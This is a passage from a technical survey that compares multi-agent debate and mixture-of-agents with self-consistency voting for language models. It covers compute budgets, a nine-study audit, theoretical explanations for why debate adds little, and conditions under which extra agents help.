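Mixture-of-agents arranges model calls in layers. In the first layer, several calls answer the question independently. Each call in the next layer reads all those answers and writes a combined one. This repeats until a final call reads the last layer's answers and gives the final answer. The agents do not defend a position or keep a history, so the prompt stays about the same length however many layers there are. In these experiments, one model made all the calls.

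| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain of thought | One call | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Multi-agent debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 calls per layer, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency, and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher. Self-refinement scored lower than a single pass. Each score is the method's best at any budget up to about 20 times that of a single pass, so the methods were not necessarily compared at exactly the same budget.

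Wunderlich and colleagues measured the budget as estimated running time on specific graphics processors. A model reads its whole prompt in one pass, so reading time depends on how fast the processors can calculate. To write, the model must load its parameters from memory again for every new token. So with the paper's formulas and hardware, reading a token takes about a twelfth as long as writing one.

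Measuring by running time makes discussion look much less demanding than counting total tokens does. With the 200-token prompt and 300-token answers from the earlier comparison, a debate with four agents and two rounds uses 5,200 input tokens and 2,400 output tokens. That is equivalent to 15 independent samples by total tokens, but only nine by running time. The best mixture-of-agents configuration makes 16 calls, most of which take five earlier answers as input. It is equivalent to 49 samples by total tokens and 20 by running time.

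Running time is a suitable measure for someone who owns the hardware, and total tokens for someone who must work within a fixed allowance. A provider's prices usually fall somewhere between the two measures.

The strongest reason to take the result seriously, however, is that self-consistency's accuracy stopped rising at around ten samples, so the 15 or 49 samples that a token budget permits would probably have added little.

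The leads are small. Debate's advantage is 13 questions in 1,000, and each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. The researchers also chose each method's best configuration on the same questions they used to score it. This probably gave debate and mixture-of-agents more chances of a lucky high score, because they have two numbers to vary and self-consistency has only one. Wunderlich and colleagues reply that the pattern holds across similar configurations, on a second benchmark (BBH) and with a smaller model.

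Their practical advice is more cautious than their headline result. They recommend self-consistency when the budget is below about three times the computation of a single pass, and they recommend adding agents to a debate instead of rounds, as Kaesberg and colleagues had done. They found that no method brought the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama above 53%, even when it used more computation than a single pass of the 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 64.3%. Switching to a larger model, where one is available, can therefore be a better use of the budget than any of these schemes.

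### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies to see how far their results depend on the baseline. Five of the studies appear above. The other four are:

- Choi and colleagues (2025), *Debate or Vote*, which compares five debating agents with a vote over their own first answers.
- Kim and colleagues (2026), *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*, which contributes coding tasks where a coordinating agent directs others.
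- Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, which mainly tests agent teams that software has designed automatically.
- Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026), *MAS-Orchestra*, which introduces a trained coordinator and compares it with earlier systems.

The table gives the average difference in accuracy, in percentage points. A negative number means that the group did worse than the baseline.

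| Study | What it held equal | Against one pass | Against a vote or equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | Thinking tokens | No data | −0.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | Iterations | No data | −4.2 |
| Yongjin Yang and colleagues | 16 answers | No data | −2.1 |
| Choi and colleagues | Number of agents | +4.5 | −3.1 |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues | Nothing, but recorded cost | −0.7 | −4.1 |
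| Ke, Ming and colleagues | Not reported | −2.8 | −7.0 |
| Smit and colleagues | Not reported | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Hangfan Zhang and colleagues | Not reported | −5.8 | −7.3 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Estimated running time | +6.4 | +2.0 |

The figure for Tran and Kiela combines debate with a second design, in which a single sequence of calls refines one answer. The figures for Wunderlich and colleagues are averages over debate and mixture-of-agents.

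Five of the studies report both a single pass and a vote, so the same group can be compared with each. The group beat the single pass in 123 of these 318 comparisons, but in 53 of the 123 it tied with the vote or lost to it. Most of those 53 wins over the single pass were narrow, and only 15 were larger than chance would easily produce. In the other 70 comparisons the group also beat the vote, but the five studies did not ensure that the vote had as large a budget as the group, so these wins do not establish a benefit at the same budget.

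Eight studies compare groups of agents with a vote or a single agent on an equal budget. Over their 474 comparisons, the groups scored 4.2 points lower on average and were ahead in 26% of cases. After allowing for chance, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts 171 comparisons in which the group was clearly worse, 35 in which it was clearly better and 268 in which neither was clearly better. The results vary so much that a new study could plausibly find an average gain.

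The average of −4.2 points probably overstates how far discussion falls behind self-consistency. The deficit was 1.6 points in the 170 comparisons with an equal budget or an equal number of answers or agents, and 5.6 points in the 304 without such a match. Unequal budgets should have made the second deficit smaller, since self-consistency usually had a smaller budget than the group in those comparisons. The larger deficit more likely reflects which systems those studies tested, and Hangfan Zhang and colleagues supplied 140 of the 304 comparisons.

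Many of the 516 configurations also use methods other than debate, such as coordinators that assign subtasks and programs that search for a good arrangement of agents. Among the 237 comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes as debate, the average deficit was 3.5 points. It falls to about 2 points without the version by Liang and colleagues, which has a judge.

The audit's main weakness is its choice of studies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi picked the first five without a search protocol and the other four from a shortlist of seven, and six of the nine were meant to question multi-agent methods. The average therefore cannot show how often discussion helps in general. The studies also tend to differ in their models, tasks and ways of matching budgets, so it is hard to tell which of these caused a difference in results.

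Some of the numbers are weak too. Jwalapuram and colleagues publish only the highest of several baseline scores, which favours the single agent. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per comparison, and small tests can mislead badly. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) measured an 18-point gain for a group on 100 customer-service tasks, but it did not recur when they repeated the run with a different random seed.

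### A test at measured token cost

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own MMLU-Pro experiment, whose token counts appeared earlier, also measured the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions. The model first generated 16 independent answers to each question, which made it possible to measure the accuracy and token use of a vote of any size up to 16. Five of those answers then became the first round of a three-round debate, so the debate and a five-sample vote started from the same answers and differed only in the exchange that followed.

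Debate reached 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. The vote over all 16 samples reached 58.1% and used 13,982. With the same number of tokens as debate, voting scored an estimated 1.5 points higher, with a 95% interval from 3.5 points lower to 6.5 points higher. A large advantage for debate is therefore unlikely on these questions, but the test cannot rule out a small one.

Voting on the debate's first answers would have scored 0.8 points less than the full debate and used about a fifth of the tokens. That difference is also well within the range expected from chance.

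In another condition, the agents read answers to different questions instead of their own. They scored 55.0%, 1.7 points below the real debate. Most of the debate's accuracy therefore did not depend on the agents reading relevant answers, though a difference this small is too uncertain to measure precisely how much the messages contributed.

Mixture-of-agents did worst. With two layers, it scored 7.2 points below a vote with the same number of tokens (interval 2.8 to 11.8 points). This contradicts Wunderlich and colleagues, who ranked it first on the same benchmark. Part of the conflict comes from counting total tokens, which penalises a method whose later calls consist mostly of input tokens. Model size may also matter, because combining several answers into a better one is itself a reasoning task, and an 8-billion-parameter model could be much worse at it than one with 70 billion. But Wunderlich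 and colleagues also found efficient mixture-of-agents configurations with the smaller model, so size does not fully explain the conflict.

### What the tests leave out

The results apply mainly to one of the four schemes that face self-consistency in these comparisons, multi-agent debate among peers.

The tests include debate before a judge only in the form that Liang and colleagues designed to raise accuracy, where the judge sees the same question as the debaters. They do not test its older purpose of helping a judge who lacks information. One recent result is more favourable to a related design. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2026), Yongqiang Chen and colleagues had agents criticise one another cooperatively to help a later judge. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, this improved error detection at equal token budgets.

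Neither the audit nor the new experiments include ReConcile, the round-table discussion scheme. The closest evidence comes from Parulekar and colleagues, who found that ReConcile scored half a point higher than a vote among the same models but used twice as many tokens. Its use of confidence may still help. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* reports that debate with confidence-weighted answers and varied starting points beat a majority vote on six benchmarks, while plain debate usually did not.

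None of these studies tests cumulative reasoning. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) offers indirect evidence about schemes that give one model several roles. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's summary, a single agent that carried out the same steps in one context matched or beat the separate agents on seven benchmarks, at a lower cost. But cumulative reasoning hides the hypothesis from its verifier, and a single context would remove that separation.

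The experiments also cover a limited range of models. Most of the recent ones used open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and Wunderlich and colleagues excluded models trained to reason at length. With those reasoning models, a debate's token use compares better with a vote's, so the results could differ. The tests also gave every agent the same information, except for one experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi that divided the evidence among the agents.

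## Why does exchanging answers often add little to a vote?

A debate among five agents begins with the same five independent answers as a five-sample vote, then adds several rounds in which the agents read one another's answers and revise their own. Researchers have proposed four explanations for why this extra work often brings no gain, and all four can be true at once. Revision may not make agents more accurate on average, agents may follow one another, they may have no new facts to exchange, and reading may leave them less room to reason.

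### Revision may not raise average accuracy

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models an agent's belief as a tally of points for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the points. In each round, it reads its own and its peers' answers and adds one point to an answer each time that answer appears.

Suppose three agents each start the cookie problem with three points for 6 and two points for 3, so each has a 60% chance of answering 6. If all three answer 6, each agent adds three points for 6 and has six out of eight, or 75%. If all three answer 3, each has three points out of eight for 6, or 37.5%. On average, 1.8 of the three answers will be 6, which gives each agent 4.8 points out of eight for 6, or 60% again.

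Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next step equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. One debate may move towards the right answer and another away from it, but the average across debates stays the same no matter how many rounds they run.

The result depends on the assumption that a right answer adds no more to the tally than a wrong one. Agents in this model count answers and never check the reasoning behind them. The theorem therefore shows that counting alone would not help, but it does not rule out that real debates can. It also requires that each agent read answers from agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail in a ring, where agents read different answers and their beliefs diverge.

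Choi and colleagues tested the idea on seven benchmarks, using five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, five of Llama 3.1 8B. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged the results over the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single run scored 67.0%, a vote over the five first answers 74.7%, and a debate with two rounds of exchange 71.5%. Exchanging answers therefore lowered the score by about 3 points compared with voting on the first answers.

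Debate's loss to voting comes almost entirely from two benchmarks. On arithmetic, voting scored 99% and debate 76% with Qwen, while voting scored 89% and debate 82% with Llama. On GSM8K, debate trailed by 5 points with Qwen and 8 with Llama. On the other five benchmarks, which cover medicine, formal logic, common sense and choosing the better of two responses, debate and voting tied on average.

The theorem concerns the average accuracy of individual agents, which changed little during the debates on most benchmarks. Qwen's agents averaged 80.2% on medical questions in both the first and the fifth round, but their average on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. In a more direct test, Choi and colleagues ran the next round of a formal-logic debate five times from the same starting point. Average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 percentage points, even though the agents were connected in a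 ring, an arrangement for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

Debate seems to have done worse on arithmetic than the theory predicts. A single run of Qwen scored 81.4%, but its agents averaged 54.0% in the first debate round. The size of the gap suggests that this round came after the agents had answered independently. If so, they abandoned many correct answers as soon as they read one another's work.

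With stronger models, voting and exchanging answers scored nearly the same. Five copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on GSM8K with a vote and 94.0% with debate. Three GPT-4 agents scored 87.2% on CommonsenseQA with a vote and 87.8% after two rounds of exchange.

Choi and colleagues also found that the way a program extracts answers can reverse the ranking of debate and voting. When they extracted GSM8K answers with Du and colleagues' method, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they told each agent to end with its answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. Some of the early gains from debate may therefore have come from answers that were easier for a program to extract.

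If debate leaves accuracy unchanged on average, making agents less likely to abandon right answers should improve it. Agents cannot tell which answers are right, so Choi and colleagues used the majority as a guide. In one version, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. In another, an agent adopts the majority answer 30% of the time and otherwise answers afresh. With Qwen and two rounds of exchange, both versions raised average accuracy from 73.3% to about 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% of a plain vote. This result makes sense because both versions keep the debate close to the vote it started from.

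A third version freezes an agent's answer as soon as it is correct. This version reached 82.9% after five rounds, but it needs the right answer in advance, so it can't be used on real questions. Its score is an upper limit on what protecting right answers could achieve.

### Agents follow one another

As with forced disagreement before a judge, a round of debate raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the round, a the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, and b the chance that a right answer becomes wrong. Then

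change in accuracy = (1 − p)·a − p·b

and the round breaks even when p = a/(a + b).

If the chance of correcting a wrong answer (a) is 0.3 and the chance of abandoning a right one (b) is 0.1, the break-even accuracy is 75%. Agents that start at 60% gain 12 points from corrections and lose 6 from new mistakes, so their accuracy rises to 66%. Agents that start at 90% gain 3 points and lose 9, so theirs falls to 84%. A second round takes the first group to 69.6% and the second to 80.4%, and further rounds bring both closer to 75%. Debate can therefore lower accuracy even when an agent is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

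The rates at which agents correct mistakes and spoil right answers after an exchange are easy to misread, because agents can change their answers without influencing one another. Suppose agents ignore their peers and answer again, with a 60% chance of being right each time. They will correct 60% of their mistakes and spoil 40% of their right answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore recommends comparing the measured rates with those of agents that answer again without reading anything.

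#### Evidence from logic puzzles

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tracked how agents changed their answers while solving logic puzzles. Each player in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents had to work out each player's role from the players' statements. Each agent first assigned all the roles on its own. The agents then discussed one player at a time and could revise that player's role after each discussion.

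Agents that began in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. When agents began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6%. The simple formula treats the chance of correcting a mistake as constant, but it varies with the model and with the other agents' answers. The other agents' answers may matter because the majority exerts pressure. Another possible reason is that wrong majorities tend to form on harder puzzles, where an agent would be less likely to correct itself anyway.

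Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports an exploratory result with five agents that had to choose among four candidates. Each agent saw partial evidence that favoured a wrong one. When an agent and its four peers had all named the wrong candidate, the agent changed its answer only 4.4% of the time after reading its peers' messages, but 63.0% of the time when those messages were replaced with ones about other questions. The task was the same in both conditions, so its difficulty alone cannot explain the difference. Agreement among the peers seems to have kept agents from changing their minds.

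Yet on the logic puzzles, agents became much more accurate during a debate. On puzzles with four players, the average agent's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 77.1%, and the accuracy of the group's combined answer rose from 17.3% to 69.3%. With eight players, the group's accuracy rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. These gains are far too large for a process that leaves average accuracy unchanged.

Two features of the experiment may explain the gains. Most teams mixed stronger and weaker models, and the agents reasoned much more when they went through the players one at a time than they had in their first answers. Wu and colleagues did not compare the debates with agents working alone and using the same number of tokens, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reading one another's arguments.

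#### What copying does to a vote

Copying can weaken a vote even if it leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged. Suppose that in every round each agent has some chance of copying a randomly chosen peer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that the agents' average accuracy stays the same, but that they eventually all give the same answer, which is right no more often than a single sample. On a yes-or-no question that each of five agents gets right 60% of the time, copying would therefore lower the majority's accuracy from 68.3% to 60%. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, copying would raise the majority's accuracy from 31.7% to 40%, because the vote no longer amplifies the more common wrong answer.

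Correlated answers also raise the accuracy that agents must reach for a debate to match a vote using the same number of tokens. Suppose five agents debate yes-or-no questions for three rounds, using as many tokens as about 22 samples, and each agent starts with 60% accuracy. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's approximation, the agents would need to reach about 70% to match a vote over those samples, even if their final answers were still independent. If the final answers had a correlation of 0.5, the agents would need about 80%. The approximation is too rough to predict results on a real benchmark, but it shows that a modest improvement in each agent's accuracy may not be enough.

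In the MMLU-Pro experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, all five agents ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer on 16.4% of the 250 questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. The debate was still no less accurate than a vote over the agents' first answers. Its main harm was to make agreement a less reliable sign that an answer is right, which would badly mislead a program that uses agreement to decide whether to trust an answer. The share of votes for the winning answer differed from its actual chance of being right by about 8 percentage points on average after independent sampling and about 27 after debate.

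#### Early agreement in failed debates

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer, on tasks including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. Individual reasoning errors were most common in round one. Errors in reaching agreement became more common in round two, when agents first saw one another's answers.

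Pitre and colleagues compared these debates with 500 that had ended correctly. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the debates in each set, but agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and only 20% of the successful ones. This suggests that the failed groups made mistakes about as often as the successful ones but were less likely to recover from them. Going from three agents to seven made reasoning errors less common but suppression of a correct minority answer more common, and the overall failure rate did not fall significantly.

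These figures show a pattern but not its cause. Language models labelled the errors, although their labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators. For the comparison with successful debates, the labelling model was not told how each debate had ended. Still, most failed debates must end with the group agreeing on a wrong answer, so some link between failure and early agreement is almost inevitable.

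### Agents with the same evidence have no new facts to exchange

In most of these experiments, every agent receives the same question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that no conversation among such agents can contain information about the right answer beyond what the question already provides. In symbols,

I(correct answer; transcript | question) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof rests on the fact that processing a text cannot add facts to it. Each message depends only on the question, the earlier messages and random sampling, and none of these brings in outside evidence.

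The cookie problem already states how many cookies a batch holds and how many people share them, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from the other agents' messages. But if only one agent had the information that a batch holds two dozen cookies, its message could give the others that fact.

The proof concerns a reader that already makes the best possible use of the question, so it does not show that debate must lose to a vote. Language models fall well short of that ideal. The product of two long numbers follows entirely from the numbers, yet a model may need many steps to find it and may make mistakes on the way. Extra computation can therefore raise accuracy without any new facts, and conversation is one way to add it. In the file-download problem from Du and colleagues, for example, ChatGPT found the right answer only after reading Bard's solution, though both had the same question.

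Sampling more answers and writing a longer chain of thought are other ways to use the same tokens. The theorem does not rank them. Debate may do no better than voting when both use the same number of tokens, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi treats this as a hypothesis to test.

Tran and Kiela use a related argument to compare debate with a single agent. Passing reasoning through messages can lose information but cannot add any, so one agent that keeps all its reasoning in one context should do at least as well as a debate that uses the same number of thinking tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that this assumes the single agent reasons equally well as its context grows. If it reasons worse over a long context, splitting the work among several agents could still help.

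Giving agents new facts makes a clearer difference. Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents look up documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining facts from several articles.

### Reading leaves less room to reason

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen and colleagues study debates in which this limit matters. Each agent has W tokens. The question takes q of them, each peer's message takes m, and a small fixed overhead takes c. In a group of n agents, the room left for reasoning is

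g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

Suppose an agent has a 2,000-token window, the question takes 200 tokens and each message takes 300. Ignoring overhead, an agent working alone has 1,800 tokens for reasoning. In a group of five it has 600, because the other four agents' messages take up 1,200.

The effect of losing this room depends on how long a solution needs to be. Nguyen and colleagues measured it by limiting how much a single agent could write. Accuracy was close to zero when the limit was too short for a solution, rose steeply once a solution could fit, and then levelled off. They describe this S-shaped curve as

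accuracy = ceiling × gᵏ / (gᵏ + g₀ᵏ)

where the ceiling is the accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is the length at which accuracy reaches half the ceiling, and k sets how steep the rise is.

#### The best group size

Adding an agent gives the group another vote but leaves each agent less room. The theory combines these two effects in a score, δ√n_eff, where δ is the chance that an agent gives the right answer minus the chance that it gives the most common wrong one, and n_eff is the effective number of votes after allowing for correlation. The best group size maximizes this score.

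The table works through the 2,000-token example with invented values. The ceiling is 90%, g₀ is 400 tokens, k is 3, the correlation between agents is 0.3, and half of all wrong answers are the same.

| Agents | Room to reason | One agent's accuracy | δ | Effective votes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 tokens | 89% | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 88% | 0.82 | 1.5 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 87% | 0.80 | 1.9 | 1.10 |
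| 4 | 900 | 83% | 0.74 | 2.1 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 600 | 69% | 0.54 | 2.3 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 300 | 27% | −0.10 | 2.4 | −0.15 |

The best group has three agents. Adding a sixth leaves so little room that the most common wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one, and voting then amplifies the mistake. In Nguyen and colleagues' example with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the score peaks at 4.9 agents.

A developer can estimate all these quantities from independent answers, without running a debate. When Nguyen and colleagues chose group sizes this way, accuracy was on average 1.4 points below that of the best size in hindsight. Always using one agent fell short by 4.1 points, and always using the largest group by 26.8. A machine-learning model fitted to the same measurements did almost as well as the formula, at 1.6 points below the best. The result is therefore stronger evidence for measuring how accuracy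 depends on reasoning length than for this exact curve.

#### Comparison with self-consistency

In self-consistency, each agent reads only the question and keeps the rest of the context window for reasoning. In debate, the other agents' answers take up some of that space, so debate can do better only if reading them raises the accuracy ceiling enough to compensate. In the invented example, the ceiling would need to rise by 2.3 points for a group of three and by 25 points for a group of five. A 25-point rise is impossible because the ceiling is already 90%.

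Nguyen and colleagues compared self-consistency with debate in 980 settings, which varied the model, benchmark, window and group size. They used five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of settings. It was significantly better in 57% of settings, debate was significantly better in 0.5%, and there was no clear difference in the rest. A single agent did at least as well as the debating group in 47% of settings.

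The gap between self-consistency and debate depended heavily on the size of the context window. With 1,200 tokens, self-consistency led by 42.0 points on average, or by 13.7 points after excluding extreme cases in which messages filled the window and left agents only a guaranteed minimum of room. With 6,000 tokens, the lead was less than one point. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the two methods remained level in windows of up to 32,000 tokens. The 93% figure therefore reflects both how well debate works and how many small windows the researchers included.

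The losses depend on reading and reasoning sharing one limit. If reading takes nothing away from reasoning, the theory predicts no best group size and no collapse as the group grows. Nguyen and colleagues note that the tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, which favoured discussion, did not use such a shared window. The position of the question in a long prompt does not explain the losses, since moving it from before the peers' messages to after them changed accuracy by less than one point on average.

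Many current models have context windows far larger than 6,000 tokens, so a shortage of room probably matters mainly when a developer sets a tight token limit. It also cannot explain why, even with plenty of room, debate only matches voting. Nguyen and colleagues held the room for reasoning fixed and measured how a peer's answer changed the accuracy ceiling. Across four combinations of model and task, the effect was small, positive in some and negative in others.

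## When do extra agents help?

One well-written prompt can replace some groups of agents. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) combined the roles in each of three small teams of GPT-4o-mini agents into a single call. On GSM8K, for example, one call replaced the three that had been used to break the problem into steps, solve it and check the result. Accuracy changed by at most 4 points on each benchmark, and token use fell by 54% on average. According to Li, one call cannot replace a group whose members use different models, hold private information, sample independently or argue for opposing sides.

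That makes such groups hard to replace, but not necessarily useful. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, discussion could raise accuracy when the agents make different mistakes, when they hold different evidence, or when something outside the models checks their work. Other researchers have studied the structure of the task and whether a program can identify the questions worth debating.

### Different models

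Different models are less likely to make the same mistake, so they should have more to correct in one another's answers. Ferreira and colleagues found signs of this in debates among small models. When the majority was wrong in round one, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, while teams of copies of one model did so 42.9% of the time.

However, drawing more independent samples can also overturn a wrong majority without any discussion. Suppose each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 60% chance of being right, and at least two of the first three answers are wrong. If a program adds six more independent answers and counts all nine, the majority will be right 49% of the time.

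A better test of discussion is therefore to compare it with a vote over the same mix of models. Ferreira and colleagues ran 80 teams of three different models on four benchmarks. Each team debated for three rounds, and separately each model gave three independent answers for a nine-answer vote. The vote averaged 89.4% and the debate 88.4%. Debate scored higher in only 83 of the 320 comparisons, and the gap was almost the same on a second sample of questions.

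Mixing models did help, but a vote was enough to get the benefit. In 19 cases, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points. In those cases, the average gain over the best member was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with a vote. Debate did relatively better in more varied teams. Debate among five agents drawn from four models tied with a 15-answer vote overall, and beat it by 2.8 points on MMLU when two of the five agents used the weakest model. That was the only significant win among 20 combinations of team type and benchmark, so it could be chance.

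*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports a larger benefit from variety, with two fully diverse agents doing better than 16 uniform ones. This held for voting as well as debate, so the result is also better evidence for using different agents than for having them talk to each other.

Mixing different models does not always help either. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), debates among different models of 7 to 8 billion parameters usually did no better than a debate among copies of the best one. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested groups of ten agents drawn from two models. Debate mostly hurt these groups too, and the agents gave in to their peers about as often as copies of a single model did. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that combining Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5-7B lowered the correlation between the agents' results by 0.175 but raised the accuracy of a vote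 by only 0.3 points.

In the round-table experiments of 2023, most of the gain came after different models had read one another's answers. But those experiments compared the discussion with a vote over one answer per model, which used fewer calls, so their results may not conflict with these findings.

Discussion between different models looks more useful for open-ended writing. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) tested five different models on two creative tasks. They scored 85.6 for quality after a debate and 79.2 with a vote on one task, and 84.1 and 78.8 on the other. The debates also made the results less varied. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests of single-model groups, debate did worse than pooling on factual writing. When they pooled nine independently written biographies, 64.6% of the claims that judges could check were correct, compared with 55.6% after a debate.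 This may be because agents can borrow each other's ideas for a story without harming it, while borrowing a false claim makes a biography worse.

The models in most of these experiments had not been trained to debate. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trained small Qwen models to do so. A mixed team without this training averaged 52.4% after debating, and every mixed team that included trained agents did better, up to 56.9%. Poor results from untrained models may therefore understate how much discussion can help.

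### Evidence split among the agents

Agents that hold different facts can tell one another something new. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1980s with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone holds point to a wrong choice and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts that individual members hold. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of these experiments which found that groups spent much more time on shared facts than on private ones, and chose correctly less often than groups in which every member had all the facts.

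Language models have the same difficulty. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) found consistent failures in its first tests, then built a benchmark of 65 such tasks on decisions in areas such as healthcare and organisational planning.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's four-candidate task, in which agents rarely disagreed with unanimous peers, is also of this kind. All five agents, which are copies of Llama 3.1 8B, see four criteria that favour a wrong candidate. Six other criteria favour the right candidate, but each agent sees only two of them. The table gives results on 200 questions.

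| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Random choice | 25.0% | None |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote over 5 answers | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 answers | 1.0% | 23,002 |

Voting gets worse with more answers because most agents, seeing only part of the evidence, prefer the wrong candidate. In the first round of debate, 78.7% of answers named the wrong candidate. Debate scored 17.2 points higher than a vote that used nearly the same number of tokens, so it succeeded by the usual standard of comparing methods at equal budgets. It still did worse than guessing, and far worse than one agent with the full evidence.

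Replacing the agents' messages with messages about other questions raised accuracy to about chance. The irrelevant messages probably helped by breaking up the agreement that had kept agents on the wrong candidate. They also made the debate 48% longer, so the two conditions differed in length as well as content.

The agents failed largely because they did not share what they knew. All five agents mentioned all of their private criteria on only 6.0% of questions. Sharing some of the evidence may not be enough. Suppose three agents each see one coin, and the group must say whether the number of heads is odd. Two agents who compare their coins know nothing about the answer until the third reports its coin.

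A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, did no better in a small follow-up of 50 questions. It scored 100% when one agent had all the evidence and 0% when five agents had to pool it. Nearly all the text it generated was private reasoning, which the other agents could not read.

If all the evidence fits in one agent's context, putting it there takes less compute and is more accurate. Splitting it among agents makes sense only when something prevents that, such as the length of the material or rules about who may see it. Even then, the agents need a reason to share what they have. Khan and colleagues' debaters had one because each had to convince a judge who could not read the story, and every genuine quotation helped.

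### Checks from outside the models

Discussion changes right answers as well as wrong ones, and a reliable check can block many of the bad changes. Without a check, a round breaks even at an accuracy of a/(a + b), where a is again the chance of correcting a wrong answer and b the chance of spoiling a right one. Now suppose a program tests each proposed change and lets through a share s of the good changes and a share e of the bad ones. The break-even accuracy becomes

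a·s / (a·s + b·e)

In the earlier example, with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the agents' accuracy fell from 90% to 84%. If a test accepts 90% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, the break-even accuracy rises from 75% to 96%. The same agents then gain 2.7 points and lose 0.9, reaching 91.8%.

The more accurate the agents are, the stricter the test has to be, because they have more right answers to lose. At 90% accuracy, the round still helps if the test lets through just under 30% of bad changes. At 98%, the round helps only if the test lets through less than about 6% of them.

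The check should come from outside the models because another copy of the same model may make the mistake it is supposed to catch, as the verifier in cumulative reasoning sometimes does. The result of running a program or querying a database does not depend on the agents' judgment. A weak test can still miss errors, though, and a program that passes three easy test cases may fail on a fourth.

There is little direct evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran debates on 80 Python problems in which the agents held different evidence and an outside check verified their work. Accuracy was 8.7 percentage points higher than with irrelevant messages, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 18.8.

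A single model can also use a good check, by sampling programs until one passes, much as in Dong and Shigida's Codeforces tests. An experiment that gives the check only to the discussing group therefore measures the value of the check, not of the discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends giving the check to both the single model and the group.

### Tasks that divide into parts

So far, the agents have mostly answered self-contained questions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied longer tasks in which agents use tools and act on what they find. They tested 260 configurations, combining six benchmarks, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five arrangements:

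- one agent working alone
- independent agents whose outputs a program joins together without comparing them
- agents directed by a coordinator
- peers who debate
- a hybrid with a coordinator and some exchange between peers.

The table gives average accuracy for the single agent and for the best and worst of the four group arrangements.

| Task | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
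| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (coordinator) | About 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (peer debate) | About 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (peer debate) | About 56% (independent) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
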